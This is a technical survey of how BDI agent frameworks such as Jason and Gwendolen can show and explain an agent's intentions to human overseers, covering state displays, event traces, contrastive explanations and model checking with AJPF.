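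When an agent inspects its own goals, the inspection can hide the goal it was working on, as an example in the Jason documentation shows. The agent pursues four goals, `start(a)` to `start(d)`, and occasionally prints what it is doing. While working on `start(c)`, it prints that its current goal is `inspect(c)`, the goal of looking at its own goals. It lists `start(a)`, `start(b)` and `start(d)` as its other goals, all waiting, but omits `start(c)`. This happens because the inspection puts a new entry on top of the stack, and the program reads only the top entries. A reporting program in the interpreter avoids this problem because it adds nothing to the agent's intentions.

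Jason has a tool for developers called the Mind Inspector, which shows an agent's beliefs, plans, events and intentions. It can update after each cycle or at a fixed interval, and it can send its output to a window, a web browser or a set of files. A web version opens by default in JaCaMo, a platform that runs Jason agents together with shared environments and organisations, according to JaCaMo's *Debug tools*. Neres, Mellado and colleagues criticise Jason's inspector in *A Graphical Interface for Visualising and Debugging MASPY Agents* because users can't move back and forth along a timeline. Their comparison also lists Jason as having no history, although Jason's documentation describes a setting that stores past states.

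The Mind Inspector is a good starting point for a developer's screen, but it shows far too much for a firefighter and doesn't show the agent's state when she needs it.

### When to take a snapshot

The simplest method is to copy the agent's state at the end of each cycle, when no change is half finished. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker note that Jason's debugger works in whole cycles. But a Gwendolen agent chooses a plan and starts on it in the same cycle, so a copy from the end of cycle 1 would show that the robot had already sent the scan command. The firefighter would never see the row for 1C. End-of-cycle copies are good enough for someone who monitors the robot or takes over the controls, but someone who wants to veto the first step needs a copy from within the cycle.

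The interpreter should make that copy between two stages and send all the items together. If the display instead read *i* just before stage A of cycle 1 and the queue just after it, the screen would show the search in both places and the rubble in neither.

In Jason, a programmer could make the copies just after the functions that select an event, a plan and an intention. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker identify these functions as points where a debugger should be able to pause the agent.

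Pausing a running agent to read it is riskier than copying its state. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker gave a debugger for the agent language GOAL to more than 200 first-year students, who worked in pairs for six weeks. Some of the 94 pairs who completed a questionnaire complained that agents behaved differently under the debugger, because the other agents kept running when one stopped. Similarly, if a robot's reasoning stops for two seconds while someone reads the screen, objects around it may keep moving.

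Tests can mislead for a similar reason. By default, each Jason agent starts its next cycle as soon as it finishes the last, but in debug mode all the agents wait until the user clicks a button. A designer who tests a display only in debug mode will find it easy to follow, and may not discover until later that it changes ten times a second in the default mode.

### How often to refresh

One of the examples in Jason's documentation refreshes the inspector every 2,000 milliseconds. At ten cycles a second, the screen would then show one cycle in 20. If the robot has four intentions that take turns in a fixed order, the same one will be current every twentieth cycle, because 20 is a multiple of four. The screen would look perfectly steady while three of the four intentions never appeared on it. In general, if *n* intentions take turns and *k* cycles pass between refreshes, the number that ever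 appear is:

```
n / (greatest common divisor of n and k)
```

With six intentions and 20 cycles between refreshes, this gives 6 / 2 = 3, so half of the intentions never appear. With seven intentions, all of them eventually appear.

Refreshing after every cycle avoids the gaps but makes the screen flicker. It is better to send an update only when something happens that an overseer might care about, such as the agent choosing a plan, sending an action, or suspending or finishing an intention. Koeman and colleagues give each intention an ID number so that it can be followed through their log. A display could use the same number to keep each intention on its own line, so the firefighter can find it again.

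Updates also take time to arrive. MASPY, the Python framework that Neres and colleagues worked on, sends its logs through a queue to a display that runs as a separate process, so the agents keep running if the display freezes. This is the right choice for a robot, but the screen can fall behind without affecting the robot's behaviour. In their tests with ten agents, a run with 100,000 intentions took 2.9 minutes, and a run with 100,000 intentions and 100,000 messages took 2.7 hours. They measured memory, processor cache and total running time, but not how late the information reached the screen, which an overseer with a veto would need to know.

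### How much of the stack to show

A stack can contain a long chain of goals. Jason's documentation shows one in which a plan for `g1` led to the goal `g2`, and so on up to `g5`. The bottom of the stack gives the reason for what the agent is doing, and the top shows what it will do next. In an invented example, the rescue robot's stack might contain, from bottom to top, "search the floor", "search room 3", "reach the doorway" and "turn left 20 degrees".

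For most purposes, the display needs the bottom goal of the stack and the lowest goal that would lead the firefighter to act differently. Here these are "search the floor" and "search room 3", because she might know that room 3 is unsafe. The whole stack would take too long to read. The top goal alone would show only that the robot is about to turn left, which she can see for herself, and the bottom goal alone would stay the same all day. No program can work out the second goal to display from the stack alone, so the designer has to mark it in advance, perhaps in the dictionary that supplies the wording. Developers and investigators can open the full stack.

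### Suspended and competing intentions

In the constructed example, the rubble intention gets its next turn in cycle 4, about a third of a second after the scan command. In that turn, its last step stores the belief `mapped`. If the scan takes two minutes, the robot will believe that it has a map long before it has one. A programmer can prevent this by suspending the intention until the scanner reports that it has finished. During the scan, however, the selected intention will always be a different one, so the firefighter would see the robot pointing its sensors at a heap while the screen showed "listening for voices".

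The display should therefore show the intention behind any action still under way, even if the agent isn't working on that intention in the current cycle. The reporting program can record the intention's ID number when it sends the action and keep the intention on screen until the action ends.

Suspended intentions are also easy to miss because the interpreter may store them separately. In Vieira and colleagues' semantics, an agent that sends a message requiring a reply suspends the intention that sent it and keeps that intention apart from its ordinary ones until the reply arrives. If the robot asks the control room whether it may lift the stones, a display that reads only the ordinary intentions will omit the one waiting for a person's reply. The robot would appear to have given up on the heap, and the control room might not realise that the robot was waiting for an answer.

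Jason's own example is more helpful because it prints "waiting" and a reason next to each suspended goal. For an overseer, the reason should come first, as in "needs your answer: lift stones?". Intentions that are only waiting their turn can go in a shorter list below, and a count may be enough if there are many.

### Stale displays

A frozen display looks the same as one showing a robot that is waiting. The surest sign of a freeze is a cycle number that has stopped rising, so every update should include the cycle number. The screen should also show the age of its information, because if the veto period is five seconds and the information is four seconds old, only one second is left to veto. The screen could turn grey when its information is more than, say, half a second old, and the robot could stop treating silence as consent until the connection is back.

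A sleeping agent also stops counting cycles. The interpreter can keep sending a regular signal while the agent sleeps, so that the display can show whether the agent is asleep or the connection is lost.

People can also make a display stale. In Neres and colleagues' interface, dragging the timeline backwards switches the screen from live mode to historical mode, while new information continues to arrive in the background. This is useful for a developer, but an operator could forget that she is viewing the past and approve a plan that the robot has already dropped. An operator's screen should return to live mode automatically and disable the approval button until it does.

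### The front of the queue

Gwendolen's default selection function works through the queue of intentions in order, so the selected intention usually isn't the most important one, though someone who reads "selected intention" on a screen may well think it is. In the constructed example, the robot senses a low battery at the end of cycle 1. The intention to store this fact gets its turn in cycle 3, and storing it adds a new intention, to respond to the new belief, at the back of the queue. The robot deals with the rubble in cycle 4. In cycle 5 it returns to the search, which sends it to another room. It doesn't choose a plan for the low battery until cycle 6.

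At ten cycles a second, this delay is only about half a second. But the fact has to wait in the queue twice, once to become a belief and once to get a plan. With 30 other intentions, each wait takes about three seconds, so the robot could spend about six seconds on minor tasks after sensing that its battery was low. An overseer might infer that the robot had judged the battery less urgent than those tasks, when it had not compared them.

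The sign of this problem is that the selected intention changes at regular intervals, always in the same order. Because this order ignores urgency, the display should give the selected intention a neutral label such as "working on now" and mark urgent intentions separately, wherever they are in the queue.

A programmer can also replace the default with a function that selects the most urgent intention. The selected intention then partly indicates importance, but only among the intentions that can run. If the most urgent one is waiting for the control room to answer, the robot selects another, and the screen shows the less important task.

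## Explaining a decision from a record of the agent's reasoning

A state report shows what the robot intends now, but the firefighter may also want to know why. Suppose she asks why it is holding a stone. The robot chose `clear_area` many cycles ago because it believed `arm_free`. It has since dropped that belief because its arm is holding the stone. A snapshot of its current state would show it clearing a heap while believing that its arm isn't free, so a sound choice would look like a mistake.

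A snapshot also can't show that the robot could have mapped the heap instead, because the interpreter empties the set of applicable plans as soon as it has picked one. A finished intention leaves the store too. To answer "why?", the robot has to keep an event trace, a time-ordered record of its decisions and changes of state. Running the robot again is a poor substitute because the timing and sensor readings will differ, so it may choose differently.

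### What to record

Koeman and colleagues record eight kinds of event:

- the creation of an intention
- the selection of an intention
- a successful check of a plan's condition
- the choice of a plan
- the execution of an action
- the addition or removal of a goal
- the addition or removal of a belief
- a change to the stack of an intention

For Gwendolen, they add a ninth, the generation of the set of applicable plans. They can also leave out most of the separate entries for goals and beliefs, because Gwendolen's entries for intentions already show changes to both.

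The list includes only conditions that held. If `clear_area` fails its check because the arm is full, the trace has no entry for the failure. The prototype can answer "why?" questions but not yet "why not?" questions. To explain why the robot didn't clear a heap, a program would have to work out what the robot believed at the time and check the condition again.

It can do this without a full copy of the beliefs for every cycle. If the trace contains the starting beliefs and every later change, the program can apply the changes in order:

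```
beliefs at step n = starting beliefs, with changes 1 to n applied in order
```

Suppose the robot has 300 beliefs, completes ten cycles a second and changes two beliefs in each cycle. Saving a full copy every cycle would store 10.8 million beliefs an hour, whereas saving only the changes would store 72,000. But someone who asks about the end of the hour would then have to wait while the program applies nearly all of those changes. Saving a full copy every 1,000 cycles as well would reduce this to at most 2,000 changes and add only 10,800 stored beliefs. Koeman and colleagues also put the current state of the intention into each entry about it, so intentions with long stacks take up more room.

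Recording takes time as well as storage. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker (2017), in *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs*, mention an earlier tool by Ko and Myers that answered "why?" questions about Java programs but wasn't suited to runs of more than a few minutes. A BDI agent is easier to trace because the recorder can log its decisions and skip most of the computing behind them. Koeman and colleagues recorded programs in the agent language GOAL this way and found that the same tests passed and failed with the recorder on. This is good evidence that recording didn't disrupt those programs, but an agent can pass a test and still run more slowly. If a veto depends on tenths of a second, the designer has to time the robot's own cycles with the recorder running.

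### Searching backwards from an action

Koeman and colleagues' "why?" button lets a user pick an action, a belief or a goal, and a program searches the trace backwards for the events that led to it. For an action, it looks for the latest choice, within the same intention, of a plan that included the action. For a plan choice, it looks for the check of the plan's condition and the event that triggered the plan. For a belief, it looks for the intention that added it. The search ends when it reaches a perception or something the programmer gave the agent at the start.

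Their sample question is why a robot performed the action `lift_rubble`. If the plan answered the goal of holding rubble, which appears in their sample trace, the full search would be:

1. The robot performed `lift_rubble` because it had chosen a plan that contained this action.
2. It chose the plan because it believed `at(5, 5)` and had the goal of holding rubble.
3. It believed `at(5, 5)` because it had perceived this.
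4. It had the goal because the programmer gave it the goal at the start.

By default, the answer stops at the second step because Koeman and colleagues don't expect end users to want the whole history. In the sample answer, `at(5, 5)` is a link that the user can click to ask why the robot believed this.

The search has to use the intention's ID number to stay within one intention. Between choosing the plan and lifting the rubble, the robot may have chosen other plans to deal with its low battery and a message from the control room. A program that took the last plan choice before the lift could then give the low battery as the reason for lifting the rubble.

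The user never sees most of the trace. The published extract has seven entries for selecting the first intention, adopting the goal of holding rubble and selecting the same intention again, and the robot does not act in any of them. Only the entry for the new goal is needed to answer a question about the lift.

The answer also omits the other applicable plans. If someone asks the rescue robot why it scanned the heap, the robot will say that it chose `map_area` because it had not yet mapped the heap. It won't mention that `clear_area` also applied, or that it chose `map_area` only because that plan comes first in the program. The trace includes the set of applicable plans, so a designer could add a line to the answer such as "clearing the heap was also possible".

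### From program terms to English

Users can't be expected to read `enactRoute(route2, t2)`, so the application's dictionary translates it as "enact route2 with target t2". The example comes from an unmanned aircraft that inspects oil rigs and chooses a path between their legs according to the wind and how much risk it should accept. A second, built-in translation handles the symbols of the programming language, so that `+!` becomes "added the goal". The aircraft's developers told Koeman and colleagues that the explanations would be useful to the experts who fly it. This is encouraging, but the developers were guessing what other people would find useful, and they had helped to write the dictionary.

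A dictionary can make a true record misleading. The rescue robot stores `mapped` without checking the map. If the dictionary turns `mapped` into "the heap has a complete map", the firefighter will read a claim that the program never tested. "The robot has finished its mapping plan" would be accurate. Similarly, "the robot has not detected anybody under the slab" is more accurate than "there is nobody under the slab", because the robot may have missed someone.

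The entries can also go out of date, because the interpreter never uses them. If a programmer changes `arm_free` so that it is also true when the arm is holding something light, the robot will behave differently, but the display will still show its arm as empty. No test of the robot's behaviour would reveal this. Someone has to reread the dictionary whenever the meaning of a belief changes. The investigator should also be able to see the original term next to the English.

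### One record for each decision

The trace in Koeman and colleagues' system consists of small events that a program has to link together afterwards. Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Davey (2024), in *Design Patterns for Explainable Agents (XAg)*, record each decision as a unit instead. Their pattern, TriQPAN, has five steps:

- **Trigger:** an event starts the decision, such as a new belief about the battery.
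- **Query:** the agent looks up what it needs to know.
- **Process:** it applies a rule to the trigger and the results of the query.
- **Action:** it does what the rule selects, which may only be to change a belief.
- **Notification:** it announces what has changed and issues a record of the whole decision.

The notification of one decision can trigger the next. For example, when the agent adopts a goal, the notification triggers the decision to activate it, which triggers the choice of a plan. Following the triggers backwards gives the chain of reasons for a decision.

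In this pattern, a decision can depend only on its trigger and the information the agent looked up. The agent also can't look anything up after acting within the same decision, so it has to start a new decision if it needs to respond to the result. As a result, the same trigger and information must always lead to the same action. An investigator can rerun the code with the inputs from a single record and compare the outcome, without the robot or the building. If the outcome differs, the record is incomplete or somebody has changed the code.

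Using the explainable agent pattern TriQPAN (Trigger, Query, Process, Action, Notification) takes some discipline, because programmers have to store all the agent's information as beliefs and make every change of state through an event. Rodriguez and colleagues built the pattern into the goal-handling part of SARL, an agent language, so programmers who use that part get most of the records automatically. For an older robot with variables scattered through its code, adopting the pattern could mean rewriting the code.

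The records go into a database that users can query about many decisions at once, such as which places the agent went through, or whether it always fetches coffee within ten minutes of starting work. A query can also run continuously. In one of Rodriguez and colleagues' examples, a search-and-rescue drone detects an object but continues towards another, because its rule is to identify the closest one first. When its battery runs low, it heads for base and ignores the next object because returning has priority. An overseer who follows the query's results as they arrive can see the reason for each change of course while the drone is still flying.

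Some of these reasons are text that a programmer typed. In the drone's code, the text "Recharge on LOW Battery" is next to the line that sends the drone home, but the program does not check that the text matches the condition the code tests. If a programmer copied these lines to make the drone return in high wind and forgot to edit the text, the record would still give low battery as the reason.

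Numbers in a record can need explaining too. In another example, an agent has to get coffee from a kitchen, an office or a shop, and rates the three plans at 30, 0 and 0 per cent. These ratings suggest that office coffee is worthless. In fact the office coffee is better, scoring 0.5 for quality against 0.3 for the kitchen's. The agent multiplies quality by cost and by a term that is 1 if the plan is possible and 0 if it isn't:

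```
kitchen = 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3
office  = 0.5 × 1 × 0 = 0      (Ann, who has the coffee machine, is out)
```

If Ann were in, the agent would choose the office. The database holds the formula and its inputs, so a better answer could distinguish options that were not possible from those that were possible but worse.

### Linking a decision to a requirement

An agent can follow its program exactly and still do something that nobody wanted. In *Requirements-based Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff (2025) therefore extend the explanation to include what the system was supposed to do. Developers and experts in the application first write requirements as short structured stories. For example, if the agent believes a staff card is available and adopts the goal of getting coffee, the kitchen plan applies. Each decision record then includes the identifier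 of the requirement behind the decision.

When a user asks why the agent chose the kitchen, the program finds the record of the decision, reads the identifier, fetches the story and checks whether the decision complied with it. The answer lists what the agent believed (it had no money, a staff card was available and Ann was out) and refers the user to the story. A monitor also checks decisions while the agent runs. It detected a range of errors that Rodriguez and colleagues had planted.

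For the rescue robot, the story might require that the clearing plan be applicable only if the robot has already mapped the heap. The condition in `clear_area` is only `arm_free`, so a monitor could report a violation the first time the plan was applicable to an unmapped heap, even if the robot then chose to map it. An investigator could also tell whether a robot had violated a good requirement or followed a bad one. But if nobody had written a requirement about walls, the robot could knock one down without violating any requirement.

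### A flight recorder for robots

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and relevant internal state so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident. Winfield and Jirotka saw this as necessary for holding people responsible and earning public trust.

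An event trace could supply the internal part of such a recorder. The sensor data matter because the trace begins with the agent's beliefs and leaves out the input that led to them. If the robot lifted a slab because it had no belief about the person underneath, only the camera images could show whether the classifier had missed her or dust had covered the lens. The two records need the same clock, since an image two seconds off could show the slab before the person crawled under it.

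A recorder for investigators also has to survive the accident. The designs from Koeman and colleagues and from Rodriguez and colleagues are for answering questions, and a database on a laptop in the control room is enough for that. But if the radio link fails just before a wall collapses, the laptop will have no record of the few seconds that matter most. The robot should keep one copy in protected storage on board and send another to the screen.

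### Picking the reasons from a goal-plan tree

Searching back through the trace shows how a decision came about, but not which of the many facts belong in the answer. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues start from the psychologist Bertram Malle's account, in which people explain their actions with three kinds of reason: what they wanted, what they believed, and what they liked or disliked. Winikoff and colleagues call the third kind "valuings" and represent them in their system as preferences between options.

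Their method uses a goal-plan tree, a diagram of an agent's goals, the alternative plans for each, and the sub-goals and actions in each plan. In their example, a visiting academic wants coffee:

```
get coffee                                        choose one
    kitchen coffee   (a staff card is available)  in order
        get a staff card                          choose one
            get own card         (has own card)
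            get colleague's card (colleague available)
        go to kitchen
        get coffee
    office coffee    (Ann is in her office)       in order
        go to office, get pod, get coffee
    shop coffee      (has money)                  in order
        go to shop, pay, get coffee
```

The brackets contain the condition for each option. Actions can also have preconditions and results. For example, getting coffee in the kitchen requires having a card and being in the kitchen, and going to the kitchen results in being there.

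To explain an action, the program works through the part of the tree above it and collects factors by four rules:

1. **Goals.** It includes the goals above the action, but skips any goal that only offered a choice. "I wanted kitchen coffee" goes in and "I wanted coffee" stays out, because the first is more informative.
2. **Beliefs that made the action possible.** It includes the preconditions of the action and of the actions before it, unless an earlier action was bound to bring them about. It also includes the condition of each option that the agent took on the way down to the action.
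3. **Beliefs that ruled out other options.** At each choice on the way down, it includes the failure of any other option's condition.
4. **Preferences.** If another option was available at one of these choices, the program includes the fact that the agent preferred the one it took.

Suppose the academic has his own card, a colleague's card is available, he has money, and Ann is out. He gets his own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) answers "why did you get your own card?" with a set of six factors. The last column of this table applies to a narrower question, "why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?"

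| Factor | Why the full answer includes it | In the narrower answer? |
|---|---|---|
| He wanted kitchen coffee | It is a goal above the action | No |
| He had his own card | The action requires it | Yes |
| A staff card was available | It is the condition for kitchen coffee | No |
| Ann was not in her office | It ruled out office coffee | No |
| He preferred his own card to a colleague's | Both were available | Yes |
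| He preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Both were available | No |

*Why Bad Coffee?* adds two more kinds of factor. If a plan fails and the agent tries another, the answer includes the failure: the academic went to the shop because he had tried to get coffee in the office and Ann had left. The answer can also include a later step that the action makes possible, as in "I needed to pay in order to get coffee". If the firefighter asks why the robot is driving towards the heap, the answer "in order to lift stones" could let her know what it will do next while she can still stop it.

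The program words a preference using notes that the designer attaches to the tree, here on the quality, cost and distance of each coffee. If quality matters most, the program can explain that the shop has the best coffee. If the agent went to the kitchen anyway, the program can explain that the kitchen was cheaper and closer. The notes have to match how the agent chooses. A Gwendolen agent with default settings takes the first applicable plan in its program, so it would be false to say that it "preferred" this plan.

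Winikoff's rules allow for an agent that tries its options in a fixed order. Its answer includes only the failed conditions of earlier options and no preferences. This keeps the agent from giving a false reason, but the answer can still omit why it chose one option over another. For example, if the two rubble plans were ordered options in a tree and someone asked why the robot mapped the heap instead of clearing it, the answer would be that it wanted to map the heap and had not yet done so. Both statements are true, but `clear_area` also applied, and the robot chose mapping because it came first in the program. None of the factors covers this order, so a designer would have to add one that does.

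### Why this and not that

People who ask why someone did something often have an alternative in mind. Philosophers and psychologists call the alternative the foil, and an answer that addresses it a contrastive explanation. Winikoff uses the foil to filter the full answer. The program drops any goal or condition that lies above both the action and the foil in the tree, since it would have supported either of them. It keeps the preconditions of the action in question but drops those of earlier actions, on the assumption that the person would have asked about an earlier action if it had surprised her. It looks at other options only from the point where the paths to the action and the foil separate.

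A colleague's card and the academic's own card are both ways to get a staff card, so the two options differ only at the last choice. The goal of kitchen coffee, Ann's absence and the preference over the shop all concern earlier choices. The remaining factors are that he had his own card and preferred to use it.

How many factors the filter removes depends on the foil. Suppose someone asks why he got his own card instead of going to the shop. These paths separate at the top of the tree, so Winikoff's rules keep all six factors. One of them is that Ann was out, which has nothing to do with the shop. The filter removes what the two actions have in common, but it doesn't check that each remaining factor concerns the foil.

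Often the person doesn't name a foil. The program then uses as foils all the actions that the agent could have started with if it had chosen differently at some choice above the action it took. It keeps every factor that it would keep for at least one of these foils. For the academic's card, the shop is one of the foils, so asking only "why?" again returns all six factors. A display could offer the likely alternatives as buttons, such as "instead of mapping?" and "instead of waiting?". The firefighter could then specify the foil with one extra tap.

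Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to see how much shorter contrastive answers are in general. Each had at least 20 nodes, up to five levels and up to five branches at each goal, roughly like a published tree for a pancake-making agent. For every action in every tree, his program made up a run in which the agent performed the action and compared the full answer with the contrastive answer for each possible foil. The median contrastive answer stopped growing once the full answers had more than about ten factors. Contrastive answers were also much shorter for two example trees from a competition for agent programs.

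This result is useful for large programs, where a full answer could fill the screen. However, the median treats all foils alike, and people may care about the distant ones, which remove less from the answer. The test also measured only length, and a short answer doesn't help if it leaves out the fact the person needed. Participants in Winikoff's survey preferred the shorter answers in only some of the scenarios.

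### Plans that repeat

The rules for the coffee tree don't represent time, which is a problem when an agent does the same thing twice. For example, a robot that checks several rooms in turn runs the same plan in each, and the plan may call itself to move to the next room. The tree has only one entry for the plan, even though the robot has used it many times with different beliefs.

Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, in *AgentSpeaX*, attach a time to every factor and work from the plans as the agent actually ran them. Each use of a plan gets its own entry, with the time at which the agent chose it. In their example, a cleaning robot moves to the next location at time 1 and picks up garbage at time 2. The answer to "why did you pick up the garbage at time 2?" includes both of these beliefs:

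```
no garbage here    time 1
garbage here       time 2
```

The times in the answer show that the robot found nothing at the first location, so it moved on and then found garbage. Without them, the robot would seem to have believed a contradiction. The question also includes a time, because the robot may pick up garbage again later for a different reason. If the robot didn't perform the action at that time, the program returns no factors.

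AgentSpeaX is meant for agents written in AgentSpeak and Jason. Jason takes the first applicable plan in the program, so the explanation mentions earlier plans whose conditions failed, and includes preferences only if the programmer has supplied them. The explaining program runs separately from the agent. In the proposed design, the agent sends it the current beliefs with each action and goal, which is simple but again requires storing full copies of the beliefs. Other agents can also use a new type of message to ask for explanations. For example, a second robot could ask the first why it left a heap alone, then decide whether to clear it.

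The system is still a prototype. Winikoff and colleagues translated the cleaning robot's trace by hand into the form the explaining program needs, although they expect to automate this. They also assume that each action appears in only one plan, or that the programmer gives it a different name in each plan. If nobody has recorded an action's preconditions, the program leaves them out of its answer, which is then less detailed but should contain nothing false.

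A more serious gap for the rescue robot is that AgentSpeaX doesn't yet fully handle plans that respond to a change of belief, as both rubble plans do. To explain them properly, the program would need to link the new belief to its cause, for instance `rubble` to the robot's decision to drive into that corridor. Koeman and colleagues' search can at least trace such a belief back to a perception, so for now it suits this robot better.

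### Answers for different readers

The cleaning robot's answer also lists five goals with names such as `ensure_pick_rec`. A programmer would recognise them, but the owner of the robot would not. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025) address this with a framework that produces explanations at three levels from the same Jason log: the implementation, the design and the domain in which the agent works. For the rescue robot, the three might look like this:

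| Level | Possible explanation | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Intention 3 chose `clear_area` for `+rubble`; `arm_free` was true | Programmer |
| Design | The robot intends to clear the heap because it believes there is rubble and its arm is free | Someone who knows how BDI agents work |
| Domain | I'm moving these stones to open the way to room 3 | Firefighter |

The domain level is the hardest. Mauri and Minor, in *Towards Explainable BDI Agents for End-users*, report that Yan and colleagues had formalised and built prototypes of the first two levels but not of this one. The table shows a likely reason. A program can turn the first row into the second by rewording it, but `clear_area` responds to rubble anywhere and contains nothing about clearing the way to room 3. Unless someone adds this purpose to the program, the domain-level sentence will be a guess.

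Mauri and Minor, working with a simulated fleet of self-driving electric tricycles, start from what potential customers wanted to know, such as "Why is my trike late?" The agent has no goal or plan called "late", so a developer lists the possible causes in advance and writes a test for each. To check whether an earlier customer caused the delay, the program finds the record of the trike's commitment to the current trip, then the commitment before it, and then the latest estimate of when that earlier trip would end. If that estimate is later than the current trip's start time, the earlier customer is a cause. Another test does the same for a stop to recharge.

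The customer gets an answer in her own terms, and the log contains the evidence for it. But the program can find only the causes on its list, which are trips and charging stops, because the system doesn't yet account for outside factors such as traffic jams. If a real trike were stuck in traffic and its previous trip had also run a minute over, the program would name the previous customer and miss the main cause. A designer could have the program compare the lengths of the overrun and the delay, and add "this does not explain the whole delay" when they don't match.

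Mauri and Minor plan to have a language model turn the result into everyday language. The programmer would then not have to write every sentence, but the model could add a cause that no test had confirmed. To guard against this, the screen could show the confirmed cause and its time under the sentence, for example "previous trip ended 14:32, yours was due to start 14:25".

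## Checking that the report is true of the agent

The main argument for basing a state report on a BDI agent is that the report and the behaviour come from the same data. The interpreter takes the robot's next step from the top of the selected intention's stack, and the display copies that stack. If the stack held `scan_heap` instead of `lift_stones`, both the display and the arm's movement would change. A report is faithful if it names the factors that produced the behaviour. A report copied from the working data is faithful by construction, because nobody has to guess afterwards why the agent acted. An account written separately from the decision, such as a language model's description of its own reasoning, needs other evidence that it is faithful.

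The argument fails if the interpreter doesn't use the data on the screen. A programmer could add a belief such as `mission(search)` only for display. If no plan mentions it, the robot would behave the same with `mission(inspect)`. The argument also fails if another part of the robot can act without the agent. A safety routine in the arm controller might pull the arm back from an obstacle while the screen still showed "lifting stones".

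A faithful report explains why the agent made a decision, but the belief behind that decision may be false. If the robot stops because it believes `rubble`, a report that gives that belief as the reason is correct, even if the camera saw blankets instead of stones.

### Exploring every run of the program

In *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and Fisher distinguish verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks that it meets people's real needs. Testing can verify an agent only in the situations the tester tries. Model checking covers every possible run of a model of the system, but someone usually has to write the model, and it may differ from the program.

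Program model checking avoids this problem by running the program itself. Java PathFinder, developed at NASA's Ames Research Center, does this for Java programs, and Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) extends it to BDI agents. AJPF can check the same Gwendolen code that the robot will run. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that the check doesn't slow the robot down, because it is done before the robot goes into service.

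AJPF runs the program and checks at each state whether a given property holds. Where the program could continue in more than one way, AJPF explores every branch. If the property fails, AJPF stops and prints an error. If it checks every branch without finding a failure, the property holds in every run that its model of the environment allows.

Many of the branches come from what the agent might perceive. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) list the perceptions an agent could receive and have the checker try every combination. This avoids having to predict how the world will behave, but the number of cases grows quickly. With ten yes-or-no perceptions, a robot could receive 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations in one reading and more than a million sequences over two.

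The properties combine words about time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until", with operators for what the agent believes (B), has as a goal (G), intends (I) and does (A). A designer could use them to check the state report too. Suppose the rescue robot stores the belief `shown` when it sends an intention to the firefighter's screen. The designer could then require:

```
B(robot, shown)  releases  not A(robot, lift_stones)
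```

This means the robot doesn't lift stones before it believes it has shown its intention. AJPF would search for a run in which the lift comes first. The formula covers only the first heap, so a working version would need a separate `shown` for each heap. The formula also can't establish that anyone read the screen.

AJPF is still in use. *Safe-ROS* (2025), for example, describes a robot architecture in which a BDI agent performs a safety function, and uses AJPF to check the agent against formal safety requirements.

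### The aircraft that should turn right

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues applied AJPF to a simulated unmanned aircraft. Its agent, the Executive, is a Gwendolen program that takes the aircraft through phases such as taxying, cruise and emergency avoidance. The Executive requests information in turn from its subsystems, which include a sensor for nearby aircraft and a route planner. The flight control system steers the aircraft.

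The Rules of the Air require two aircraft that approach head-on, with a danger of collision, to turn right. Webster and colleagues express this rule as:

```
always ( B(exec, intruderAircraft)
         implies eventually B(exec, flightPhase(emergencyAvoid)) )
```

AJPF confirmed that whenever the agent believes an intruder aircraft is on a collision course, it eventually believes that it has switched to emergency avoidance. This holds for every possible sequence of messages in the model.

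The proof does not show that the aircraft turns right, because the formula doesn't mention a direction. Webster and colleagues assume that the planner will produce a route to the right, that the sensor is accurate and that the flight control system will follow the route. If the planner produced a route to the left, the proof would still be valid. "Eventually" also has no deadline, so switching ten minutes later would satisfy the formula.

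The second half of the formula is a belief about the agent itself, which may not match what the aircraft is doing. In the landing plan published by Webster and colleagues, the agent stores its new flight phase just before it sends that phase to the vehicle. If the emergency plan uses the same order and the message gets lost, the agent would still believe it was avoiding the intruder, and a state report would show "emergency avoidance" while the aircraft flew straight on.

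Webster and colleagues use the same formula for two more rules, which require the commander to take all possible measures to avoid a collision and forbid an aircraft from flying so close to another that it creates a danger of one. They argue that the Executive can do nothing more than change the phase in this design. That describes the agent's part fairly, but a regulator who saw three verified rules might not realise that a single proof was used for all of them. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating such properties into natural language so that people without formal training can compare them with the requirements. A pilot who read this formula in English would probably ask why it leaves out the word "right".

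Properties about an agent's actions give better evidence than properties about its beliefs. Webster and colleagues wrote two versions of a rule about closed airspace. In the weaker version, an agent that learns of a closure must eventually believe it has diverted. In the stronger version, the agent must request a new route from the planner, receive the route and send the instruction to fly it. A program that only updated its beliefs could pass the weaker check but would fail the stronger one.

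Some rules involve distances, which a model made only of messages can't represent. To check that the aircraft stays at least 500 feet from others, Webster and colleagues added a simple physical model of a head-on encounter. It gave a minimum separation of 1,129 feet, but their flight simulator gave 820. The 309-foot difference was nearly as large as the simulator's 320-foot margin above the limit. The model's figure was too high partly because its aircraft changed direction instantly. With a realistic turn rate, the model gave 929 feet. The aircraft in the model then stayed at least 500 feet away at every sensor range checked, from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre.

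This result covers one kind of encounter, in which the intruder never changes course. Webster and colleagues warn that a more detailed environment can reduce what the checker covers. For example, if no aircraft in the model approaches head-on, the checker never explores how the agent responds to a head-on approach.

Webster and colleagues' most useful finding for state reports was a bug that violated one of the properties they checked. The property required the agent to eventually delete every belief about its fuel level, so that old readings wouldn't build up. AJPF found the violation in less than six minutes. To trace it, they switched on a detailed output that was close to a full state report, listing the last completed stage and the agent's beliefs, goals, current intention and other intentions. The output showed that the aircraft had finished its mission and still held a fuel reading.

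The agent received fuel readings at three points in the mission but deleted them at only two. It could therefore hold two different fuel levels and approve a route that needed more fuel than it had. Trials in the flight simulator had missed the bug because the aircraft always had plenty of fuel. A report that gave the old reading as the reason for approving a route would have been faithful, since the reading did affect the decision, but wrong about the fuel.

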